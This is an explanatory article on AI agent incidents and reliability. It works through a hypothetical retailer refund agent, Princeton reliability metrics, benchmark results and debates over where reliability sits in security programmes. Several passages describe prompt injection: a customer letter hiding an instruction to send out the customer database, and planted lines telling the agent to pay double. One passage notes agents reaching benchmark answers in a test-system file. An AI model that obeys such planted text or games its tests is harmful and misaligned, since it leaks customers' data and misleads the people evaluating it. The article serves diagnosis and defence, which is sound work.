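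Other duties depend on the customers and the business. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws. Many cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, so a leak of order histories may not require notice. HIPAA covers health information, and other US laws apply to financial companies and critical infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the European Union's NIS2 and DORA laws may require reports when an incident affects essential services or financial companies' systems.

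Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also places a reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Companies that provide high-risk systems should check which dates apply, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's high-risk rules.

To diagnose the leak, the AI engineers can search the letters for the customer's email address. If they find it in a suspicious letter, they can run the same task with and without the letter in an isolated copy of the system that can't send real email. If the agent chooses the wrong address in 60 of 200 runs with the letter and in none of 200 without it, the letter almost certainly caused the leak. If the agent makes the mistake three times with the letter and four times without it, the engineers should look for another cause.

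Even a clear result doesn't show whether anyone attacked the retailer. The letter might contain a hidden instruction to send out the customer database, or an innocent request to "send everything to my sister" that the agent interpreted far too broadly. The security team can assess whether someone tried to hide an instruction, while the safety team looks at why the agent misunderstood the request. In the innocent case, no adversary or operator directed the agent to leak the records, so the leak could be a control incident under the NIST, NSA and CISA definition.

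The departments may have a stake in the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States, a company could be liable for harm caused by its model if it had no guardrails, but might escape liability if users defeated guardrails that followed best practice. The retailer might therefore prefer to blame an attacker. Having AI engineers lead the diagnosis doesn't remove this problem, especially if they built the agent, so both supporting teams should be able to record a disagreement.

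Some fixes work whatever the cause. The product team can make the email system reject any attachment containing more than one customer's records, and allow messages only to the address on the relevant order. If the engineers find hidden instructions, the security team should also add similar attacks to its tests. If they find that the agent confused customers' names, the safety team should test it on many pairs of customers with similar names.

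Both teams should test the repaired agent before the product team restores its access. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, restoring the service in stages and monitoring it more closely during recovery. The retailer might let the agent draft emails for a week while employees send them.

The coalition also recommends a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. The coordinating executive should record the cause, give each remaining repair an owner and a deadline, and decide which team pays for it. The review should look for near misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. If employees had corrected three wrong addresses in the agent's drafts the month before, the retailer needs to find out why nobody reported the errors.

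## How is the reliability of an AI agent measured?

Researchers measure an agent's reliability by giving it the same tasks several times, under normal and altered conditions, and checking how much the results change. Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. Reliability also depends on whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, copes with small changes, signals when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it does.

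Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve reliability metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and applied them to 14 models. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy in models released from early 2024 to late 2025. The gap persists in tests of newer models, but its size depends heavily on the task.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

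Suppose the retailer tests two refund agents on 100 requests, five times each, and both succeed in 80% of attempts. Agent A always gets the same 80 requests right and always fails on the other 20. Agent B has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt. A therefore succeeds in all five runs on 80% of the requests, while for B the expected share is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A is easier to deploy if the retailer can tell in advance which requests A will get wrong. If all 20 involve orders paid partly by gift card, the retailer can send such requests to its staff and leave the rest to A. This doesn't work for B, which could fail on any request, so an employee would have to check them all. B might also pay one customer and refuse another with the same claim.

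Fixed failures have drawbacks too. If the 20 requests have nothing obvious in common, the retailer can't route them elsewhere. If they all come from customers who write in Polish, the same people are affected every time. B is also the better choice when someone can check its work before using it. B has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.2⁵), whereas A fails the same requests however often it tries. Programmers can often take advantage of this by testing several versions of a piece of code, but the retailer can't do the same with refunds because each attempt could pay out money.

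*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar difference between two recent models when it tested coding agents five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on 9. The paper recommends Astra, for its reliability, to users who need a single attempt to be right. That advice holds only if they know which tasks Astra does dependably, because across all tasks a single attempt by Opus was slightly more likely to earn full credit (26.6% against 23.4%).

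### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. Their "safety" dimension is narrower than AI safety in general, covering only whether an agent breaks the rules set for its task and how much harm results.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
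|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task |
| | Types of action | Whether it uses the same mix of actions in each run |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much its costs and running time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change |
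| | Prompt | Accuracy when the same request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Both of the above in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

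Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a particular task. The score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B would average about 0.49. With many more runs, B's score would fall towards 0.36, so a test with only five runs makes a random agent look more consistent than it is.

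Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. If the refund agent handles 80% of requests correctly in their original wording and 68% after someone rephrases them, its prompt robustness is 0.85.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is. The Brier score is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

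where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and wrong incurs a penalty of 0.81 for that task, compared with 0.01 if it is right. Calibration alone can mislead a buyer. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use its answers to decide which refunds to check.

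The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a medium violation in 2% of tasks gets a high score of 0.99, but for the retailer this means 20,000 violations in a million requests. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and average only the other three dimensions.

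### What the Princeton tests found

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, simulated customers ask an agent to change bookings, cancel flights or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort calibration in particular. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that a confident, correct agent looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

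Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tool calls fail, for a total of over 500 benchmark runs. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random. An agent running at a higher temperature could be less consistent than these results suggest.

The final version of the study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives their scores.

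| Score | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

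The most accurate agent succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, the same rate as the two imaginary refund agents. Its outcome consistency was 0.85, closer to agent A's 1 than to agent B's 0.49, so most of its failures were probably concentrated in particular tasks. The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it failed so regularly. A buyer should therefore consider consistency and accuracy together.

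The final version also corrected two mistakes without changing the general finding. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, so agent B would have scored about 0.33 instead of 0.49. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the original results, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is now out of date. The team also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in a file on the test system and on public websites, and blocked these routes.

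But comparing the two trends directly exaggerates the gap, because reliability scores start much higher and have less room to rise. The most accurate agent has an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 16.7% for the least accurate, so it fails 76% less often. Its overall reliability is 0.85, compared with 0.69, so its shortfall from a perfect score is about 52% smaller. Reliability still lags by this measure, but the tracker's description, "small improvements", understates the difference between those two agents.

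### Newer models and other tasks

The tracker doesn't include models released after May 2026, but other researchers have tested some of them for consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four versions right four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

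That drop is smaller than random failure would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on every try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster in certain questions. Across all models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the retailer might reasonably let such a model read complaint letters but have a person look at photographs of damaged goods. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, so the percentages don't show how often a model fails at simple tasks in general.

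Results for agents vary much more:

- In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of calls to other software, the leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between their average success rate and their rate of succeeding in all five runs. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3 points.
- In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 62.7% of single attempts and in all five attempts on 46.1% of tasks. Independent failures at the same rate would have given about 10%.
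- In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 91.12% of business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 30.62% in all 20.

The small losses in *APIFlow-Bench* are the best evidence against a universal reliability gap. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that point. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), from the same group, found some support for the opposing view that accuracy and consistency improve together. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, they tested five agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent. The sample was very small, and all five agents used OpenAI models.

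The Princeton team's good scores for handling faults also need some caution. The team set 20% of tool calls to trigger a fault, but according to its pseudocode, the test software then made up to three recovery attempts, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls would therefore have failed permanently. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used harsher conditions, in which up to 60% of calls returned an error or a delay. Agents could still usually complete a task at least once in three attempts, but their rate of completing it all three times dropped sharply. If the retailer's order database is often slow or unavailable, the *Claw-Eval* result is more relevant.

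### Criticisms of the scores

On PREreview, a site for commenting on new research, a review of the preprint objects to combining the metrics with equal weights because companies care about different failures. The tracker's results support this objection, since the agent with the highest robustness score (0.99) also had the lowest outcome consistency (0.55). Rabanser and colleagues agree that companies may need other weights and should look at the separate metrics. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses the Princeton measures without a combined score and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing begins.

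The reviewer also points out that both sets of tasks are general-purpose, and that an AI model rated how harmful each violation was, though its reliability as a judge had not been fully established. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests adding two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on other systems or keep a memory. Recoverability matters a great deal to the retailer, because a deleted order history is a much smaller problem if someone can restore it in five minutes.

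The reviewer also objects that an agent's stated confidence may depend on how the researchers phrase the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most companies have no other option, because developers don't give them access to a model's internal workings. That is a fair defence of measuring stated confidence, but the results give little reason to trust it. On τ-bench, nearly all the agents were severely overconfident. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. The retailer shouldn't let an agent pay refunds automatically whenever it reports 80% confidence, unless the retailer has checked how often the agent is right at that level on its own customers' requests.

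### How reliable does an agent need to be?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their post that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) applies the same range to reliability in critical infrastructure and also argues that unreliability is itself a security threat. Neither document derives the range, so it is best read as an informed judgement.

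The range is hard to apply without knowing what it measures. NIST's definition of reliability, which the Princeton researchers quote, refers to performing "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The claim about 99.9% specifies neither the interval nor the conditions, which can make a large difference. If an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, can't recover from a mistake and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish only about 90% of its tasks correctly. To finish 99.9% of them correctly, it needs 99.999% accuracy at each step.

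The severity of failures matters as much as their frequency. Across a million refund requests, an agent with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times, and one with 99.999% accuracy fails 10 times. If a typical failure is a refund that is 20 dollars too high, 1,000 failures cost 20,000 dollars, which may be less than the retailer would pay employees to check every request. But even 10 failures would be too many if each one deleted the customer database.

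Safety engineers set stricter targets for worse outcomes. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but allows a reading light to fail more often. By that standard, the Princeton range is too strict for some of an agent's mistakes and too lenient for others. It also matters whether the target applies to the model or to the whole system. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong may almost never cause a serious loss if the payment system enforces a limit and an employee must approve anything unusual. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar allowance for tools whose work a person reviews before it takes effect.

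The Princeton researchers' claim that no current agent comes close to 99.9% reliability is better supported. The best agent on their tracker reached 80.0%, and even on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions, the leading models reached only 96% to 98%. An agent that does one narrow job might do better, though, because these tests cover a wide variety of tasks. In their post, the Princeton researchers reject a straight-line projection of the current trend, which they calculate would reach 100% reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

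A company would also struggle to prove that its agent had reached the target. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, the retailer would need about 3,000 independent test requests without a failure, or about 300,000 for 99.999%. The τ-bench part of the Princeton study gave each agent 26 tasks five times, or 130 attempts under normal conditions, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 2%. The retailer will usually find it cheaper to make the most damaging mistakes impossible, or at least reversible, than to prove that they are rare enough.

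## Does a security programme need reliability as a third part?

A company should test its AI agents for reliability before release, but it usually doesn't need a third department or risk category to do so. Suppose five customers each tell the retailer's refund agent that a 20-dollar mug arrived cracked. They use the same words, attach equally clear photographs and are all entitled to a refund. The agent pays three and refuses two. Nobody attacked it, no data leaked and its replies were polite, so the security and safety teams may both see no reason to act.

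People who have tried to classify such failures disagree about where reliability belongs. Some treat it as a separate category, some as the basis of every other property, and some as a broader term covering both safety and security. Others treat a lack of reliability as a security threat.

### A separate category

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, made reliability a separate category in AIUC-1, its certification standard for agents. The January 2026 version, reproduced in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, has 49 controls under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Four come under reliability. Two call for safeguards against false answers and against tool calls that exceed the agent's authority, and two call for outside testers to check for the same problems at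 least every three months.

None of the four controls addresses whether an agent makes the same decision twice. The one on tool calls also overlaps with a security control that restricts an agent's actions to its declared purpose. An agent that paid a refund above its limit would violate both, so the retailer would still have to decide which team should deal with it.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses a refund agent as an example. The risk is that the agent issues an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The evidence consists of tool permissions, transaction limits, records of tool calls and sometimes human approval, followed by a test in which an assessor attempts forbidden actions. The agent that refused two of the five customers could pass all of this, because a 20-dollar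 refund is within its authority and a refusal doesn't use a payment tool.

AIUC's commercial position also affects how much a certificate is worth. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. Its founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. That gives AIUC a reason to look for expensive failures, but less reason to care about wrongly refused $20 refunds, which are unlikely to lead to an insurance claim. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering an assurance certification. The partnership may bring more outside scrutiny.

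### The base of the other properties

NIST gives reliability a more basic role in its AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the first of which is "valid and reliable". The other six are safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

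NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base for the other trustworthiness characteristics. A system is valid when evidence shows it meets the requirements of its intended use. Reliability is the goal that a system operate correctly overall, under expected conditions and throughout its life, so it involves more than consistent answers.

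A system can be secure without being reliable, however. NIST mentions systems that are inaccurate but secure, and calls them undesirable. The retailer's agent could refuse valid claims at random while its passwords and customer records remained safe. Under the framework, the retailer shouldn't trust such an agent, but NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and doesn't assign the repair to any department.

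NIST is revising the framework but had not published a new version by early December 2026. Its plan for a companion guide on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, still relies on the characteristics that NIST defined in the original.

### The wider term

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defines reliability as consistently following rules of behaviour in varied circumstances. Its AI Reliability Map has five kinds of rule and two kinds of circumstance (normal use and attack). The table applies the map to the refund agent.

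| Kind of rule | In normal use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Pays every valid claim | Ignores a hidden line telling it to pay double |
| Data protection | Keeps one customer's orders from another | Keeps them from someone posing as the customer |
| Product safety | Never suggests mixing bleach and ammonia | Never does so when a prankster disguises the question |
| Frontier safety | Doesn't volunteer help with weapons or hacking | Refuses such help despite a jailbreak |
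| Psychosocial limits | Doesn't play on a lonely customer's feelings | Doesn't do so when planted text tells it to |

Security is a column in this map, and some of the rows come from safety. MLCommons argues that nobody can test an AI system's security in isolation, because a tester has to try to make the system break a particular rule, and it may resist well on one rule and badly on another. An ordinary request can also lead a system to break a rule. For instance, an agent helping a customer find a parcel delivered to the wrong house might give her the neighbour's name and phone number.

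This is a good way to plan tests. It would have exposed the problem with the mugs, which belongs in the top left cell. But the map covers only how an AI system behaves, and MLCommons leaves the ordinary software and hardware underneath to existing methods. The retailer couldn't use the map as its whole security programme because it leaves out threats such as someone copying the model's weights from a server.

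### A security threat without an attacker

In March 2026 researchers at Princeton University told CAISI that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an adversary. Responding to CAISI's concern about uncompromised models, they argued that an agent without a misaligned goal can still be a threat because it may behave differently each time. Their example is an airline's AI agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, which they call inconsistent enforcement of access controls and policies.

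Whether they are right depends on what the agent is deciding. If it decides who may see an order history and lets a stranger in on three attempts out of five, its access control has failed, which is plainly a security failure. Two wrong refusals over whether a mug looks cracked are bad decisions, but they expose nobody's data and change nobody's records. Calling them access control failures doesn't help anyone prevent them.

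The same inconsistency can still help a cheat. Suppose the agent approves 60% of requests at random, whether or not the mug is cracked, and treats each request as new. A fraudster who asks three times has a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of getting paid at least once. An honest customer is more likely to accept the first answer, and has a 40% chance of losing her money. The retailer's security team should care about the fraudster, but blocking repeat requests alone does not help the honest customer.

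The Princeton researchers also warn about systems in which agents use each other's output. If a second agent at the retailer counts refused claims when it scores customers for fraud, two people with identical cracked mugs will get different scores, and nobody looking at the second agent alone would see why.

The legal evidence cited for calling this a security matter is weaker. It is a 2024 Canadian decision that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. A company must therefore expect to answer for its agent's mistakes, but that is true whichever department handles them.

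### What older engineering fields decided

Computer engineers classified reliability as part of dependability long before AI agents existed. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr define dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and give it five attributes: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security shares availability and integrity with dependability but does not include reliability.

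The taxonomy separates availability (readiness for correct service) from reliability (continuity of correct service). An agent that spends one second of every hour restarting is available 99.97% of the time, but it can never finish a two-hour job if each restart erases its progress.

On this account, reliability belongs to a neighbouring discipline that overlaps with security, and is not a missing part of security itself. A company could leave it there if somebody applied that discipline to its AI agents. Many companies have engineers who keep their servers running, but an agent can refuse valid claims even when its server is working.

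In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of her examples is a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers were told to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. The computer had just added a catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a warning about low oil in a gearbox. It held the flow where it was, and the reactor overheated even though every component had done what its designers required.

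The refund agent could fail in the same way by recommending bleach and ammonia every time a customer asks about stains. It would be consistent but very dangerous. An agent that times out on half of its requests and passes them to staff is unreliable, but it may be quite safe.

Leveson's distinction is a problem for anyone who treats safety as part of reliability, as MLCommons and the Princeton researchers do. They can reply that they measure reliability against rules, including rules against causing harm, so an agent that recommends toxic mixtures would score badly. That reply works only if someone has thought of the necessary rule. The reactor's programmers had not, although the computer obeyed the rule they gave it for faults.

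### The case for a third part

The best argument for a third part is that some failures involve neither an attacker nor a harmful design. The retailer wrote a fair refund policy and gave it to an agent with sensible permissions, but the agent applied the policy to only some customers. Lin and colleagues' broad definition of safety might cover the lost 20 dollars as an unintended harm, but a safety team that checks for dangerous advice would probably not look for it.

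These failures also need a different kind of test. A reviewer who tries the mug request once has a 60% chance of seeing the agent pay, and may conclude that it works. If she tries five times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five agree is

0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 9%

so she has about a 91% chance of noticing the inconsistency. Rarer faults take much more work. If the agent wrongly refuses 1% of such requests, five attempts will reveal it only about 5% of the time, and she would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a single refusal. Neither a penetration test nor a review of the agent's replies normally involves asking the same harmless question 300 times.

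Failures like this may also have no owner. Security staff see no intruder, and lawyers may not hear about them until a customer complains. The product team may count the agent as a success because it handles most refunds without help.

Naming the problem could help, because companies tend to neglect whatever their lists leave out, as medical device makers neglected cybersecurity. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk, lists cybersecurity, privacy, supply chain, operational technology, the Internet of Things and "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI. Reliability isn't on the list. A company could include it under AI, but one that copied the headings into its own risk list might overlook it.

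### The case against

Integrity and availability already cover much unreliable behaviour. If an inconsistent agent sometimes deletes records or pays claims it has no authority to pay, the retailer has an integrity problem, and if the agent sometimes crashes, the retailer has an availability problem. Security teams have controls for both. The unreliable behaviour left over is mostly wrong decisions within the agent's authority, such as the two refusals. Someone could stretch availability to cover these, since the 2004 taxonomy defines it as readiness for *correct* service, but a security team's monitors usually check whether a system responds and seldom check whether the response is right.

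Wrong decisions within an agent's authority look a lot like ordinary product defects, which companies already have people to handle. The staff who wrote the refund policy know which claims are valid, and a penetration tester would have to ask them.

The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks in the US, takes a similar view of AI as a whole. In a framework for its examiners, it tells them not to treat AI "as a separate and distinct risk category". AI can create or increase risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and banks should manage its effects within those categories. The framework's sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing, cybersecurity and operational resilience, so it covers the work associated with reliability without a category of that name. The framework is new and written for banks, which have larger risk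 departments than most retailers, so it shows that the arrangement is possible but not yet how well it works.

A wider remit could also dilute security work. HackerOne's survey found that most CISOs don't yet include AI systems in offensive testing. A team that hasn't yet attacked its own agents shouldn't spend its time checking how reliably they handle ordinary requests. If the agent handles a million requests a year and gets 1% wrong, recording each error as a security incident would also add 10,000 entries to the list the team needs to find intruders.

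The weak point in the case against a third part is that the product team isn't independent, since the people who want to launch the agent would also decide whether it is consistent enough to launch. But a company can solve that without a new category. For important systems, AIUC recommends that someone outside development and operation challenge the test plan and the thresholds. Someone from risk management or internal audit could do this at the retailer, and a manager from another department could do it at a small company.

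### Other candidates for third place

Privacy has at least as good a claim as reliability to be the third part. AIUC, NIST and the OCC all list it separately from security. Privacy also covers harm that security misses. If the retailer used complaint letters that mention illnesses to choose which products to advertise, it might violate its customers' privacy even if no outsider saw the letters and every employee who read them had permission. NIST adds that an AI system may be able to infer previously private facts about people.

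But privacy needs a place in the security programme less than reliability does, because a legal or privacy team usually owns it already. These teams carry out the specific duties that data-protection law gives companies. No comparable law requires a general retailer to prove that its agent decides identical claims the same way.

Resilience is closer to security. NIST pairs the two, and calls a system resilient if it can recover and work normally again when something unexpected goes wrong. It treats security as the broader term, which also covers avoiding attacks and protecting against them. Most security teams already plan for recovery, for example by keeping backups, so resilience is better seen as part of their work than as an addition. Resilience does little to help with the mugs, because a refund service that runs normally but makes bad decisions has had no disruption to recover from.

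Fairness is another candidate, and consistency is part of it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asks in its principles for AI in financial services that outputs be consistent and reasonably replicable when different users enter similar prompts, including when demographic information varies. If the two customers who lost their money both lived in poor neighbourhoods, the retailer might have a discrimination problem. Repeating the same request with only the address changed would help distinguish bias from random variation.

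There is no natural reason to stop at three parts. AIUC has six categories and NIST has seven characteristics, and each has some merit. A company gains more by checking what a new category would change than by settling on a number.

### Testing the refund agent

The four ways of placing reliability lead to different requests for evidence about the agent that pays three of five identical claims.

| Source | Where the failure belongs | Evidence before release |
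|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Nowhere clear, unless the agent also states something false | Tests for false answers and unauthorised tool calls |
| NIST | Valid and reliable | Testing or monitoring, with thresholds left to the company |
| MLCommons | A functionality rule in normal use | A test of that rule, in normal use and under attack |
| Princeton University | A security threat caused by inconsistency | Repeated runs under several conditions, and minimum scores |

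Adding reliability as a third category probably wouldn't change who owns the agent's decisions if someone already does. The head of product is responsible for the refund policy and can change how the agent applies it. If nobody at the retailer owns the agent's decisions, the new category might prompt someone to name an owner. But if the category is part of the security programme, that owner is likely to be the CISO, who may have no authority over refund decisions.

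It would change the controls even less, because an engineer would design much the same ones whether the retailer called the problem reliability, safety or a bug. The best repair is to take the easy decisions away from the agent. The payment system could pay any claim under 50 dollars that comes with a photograph within 30 days of delivery, up to a yearly limit for each customer, and the agent would only collect the facts. Claims that don't fit the rule could go to an employee.

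The retailer has to test whether the agent's decisions are correct as well as consistent. Having the agent remember its first decision on each order and repeat it would make it consistent and stop a fraudster from asking until he gets a yes. But an honest customer who was wrongly refused the first time would then be refused every time. The retailer should also keep a record of refusals and have someone review a sample, because a log of payments would include only customers who were paid.

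The biggest change would be in the evidence required before release. A retailer that reviews only safety and security could approve the agent after a penetration test and a check for harmful advice, without running any request twice. The Princeton University researchers recommend minimum reliability scores that an agent must reach before it moves from testing to real use. These minimums would be higher for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. The retailer could add them to its existing release checklist.

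For example, a company could test its claims agent on 200 past claims, some valid and some not, for which its staff agree on the right answer. It would run each claim five times in its original wording and five times in a reworded version, for a total of 2,000 runs. It might then require the right decision in all ten runs for at least 196 claims. That threshold is only an illustration, and a company whose agent approved medical treatment would want a much stricter one. IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital industries, has published guidance on testing AI applications before release, including how to decide which scores are good enough and how much testing each setting needs.

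The product team would run the test, and someone outside the team would approve the threshold beforehand and check the results. The security team would need to be involved wherever the agent controls access, such as when it confirms a customer's identity before discussing an order. In those cases, a stranger getting access in one run out of ten is enough reason to stop the release.

The retailer would have to repeat the test when the agent changes. A larger model can be less consistent than a smaller one, as the Princeton researchers found, because it has more ways to approach a task. AIUC lists a new model version, new instructions, new tools and higher approval limits among the changes that should prompt a reassessment. A vendor's routine model update could therefore require another 2,000 runs, even if the retailer has not changed the agent itself.
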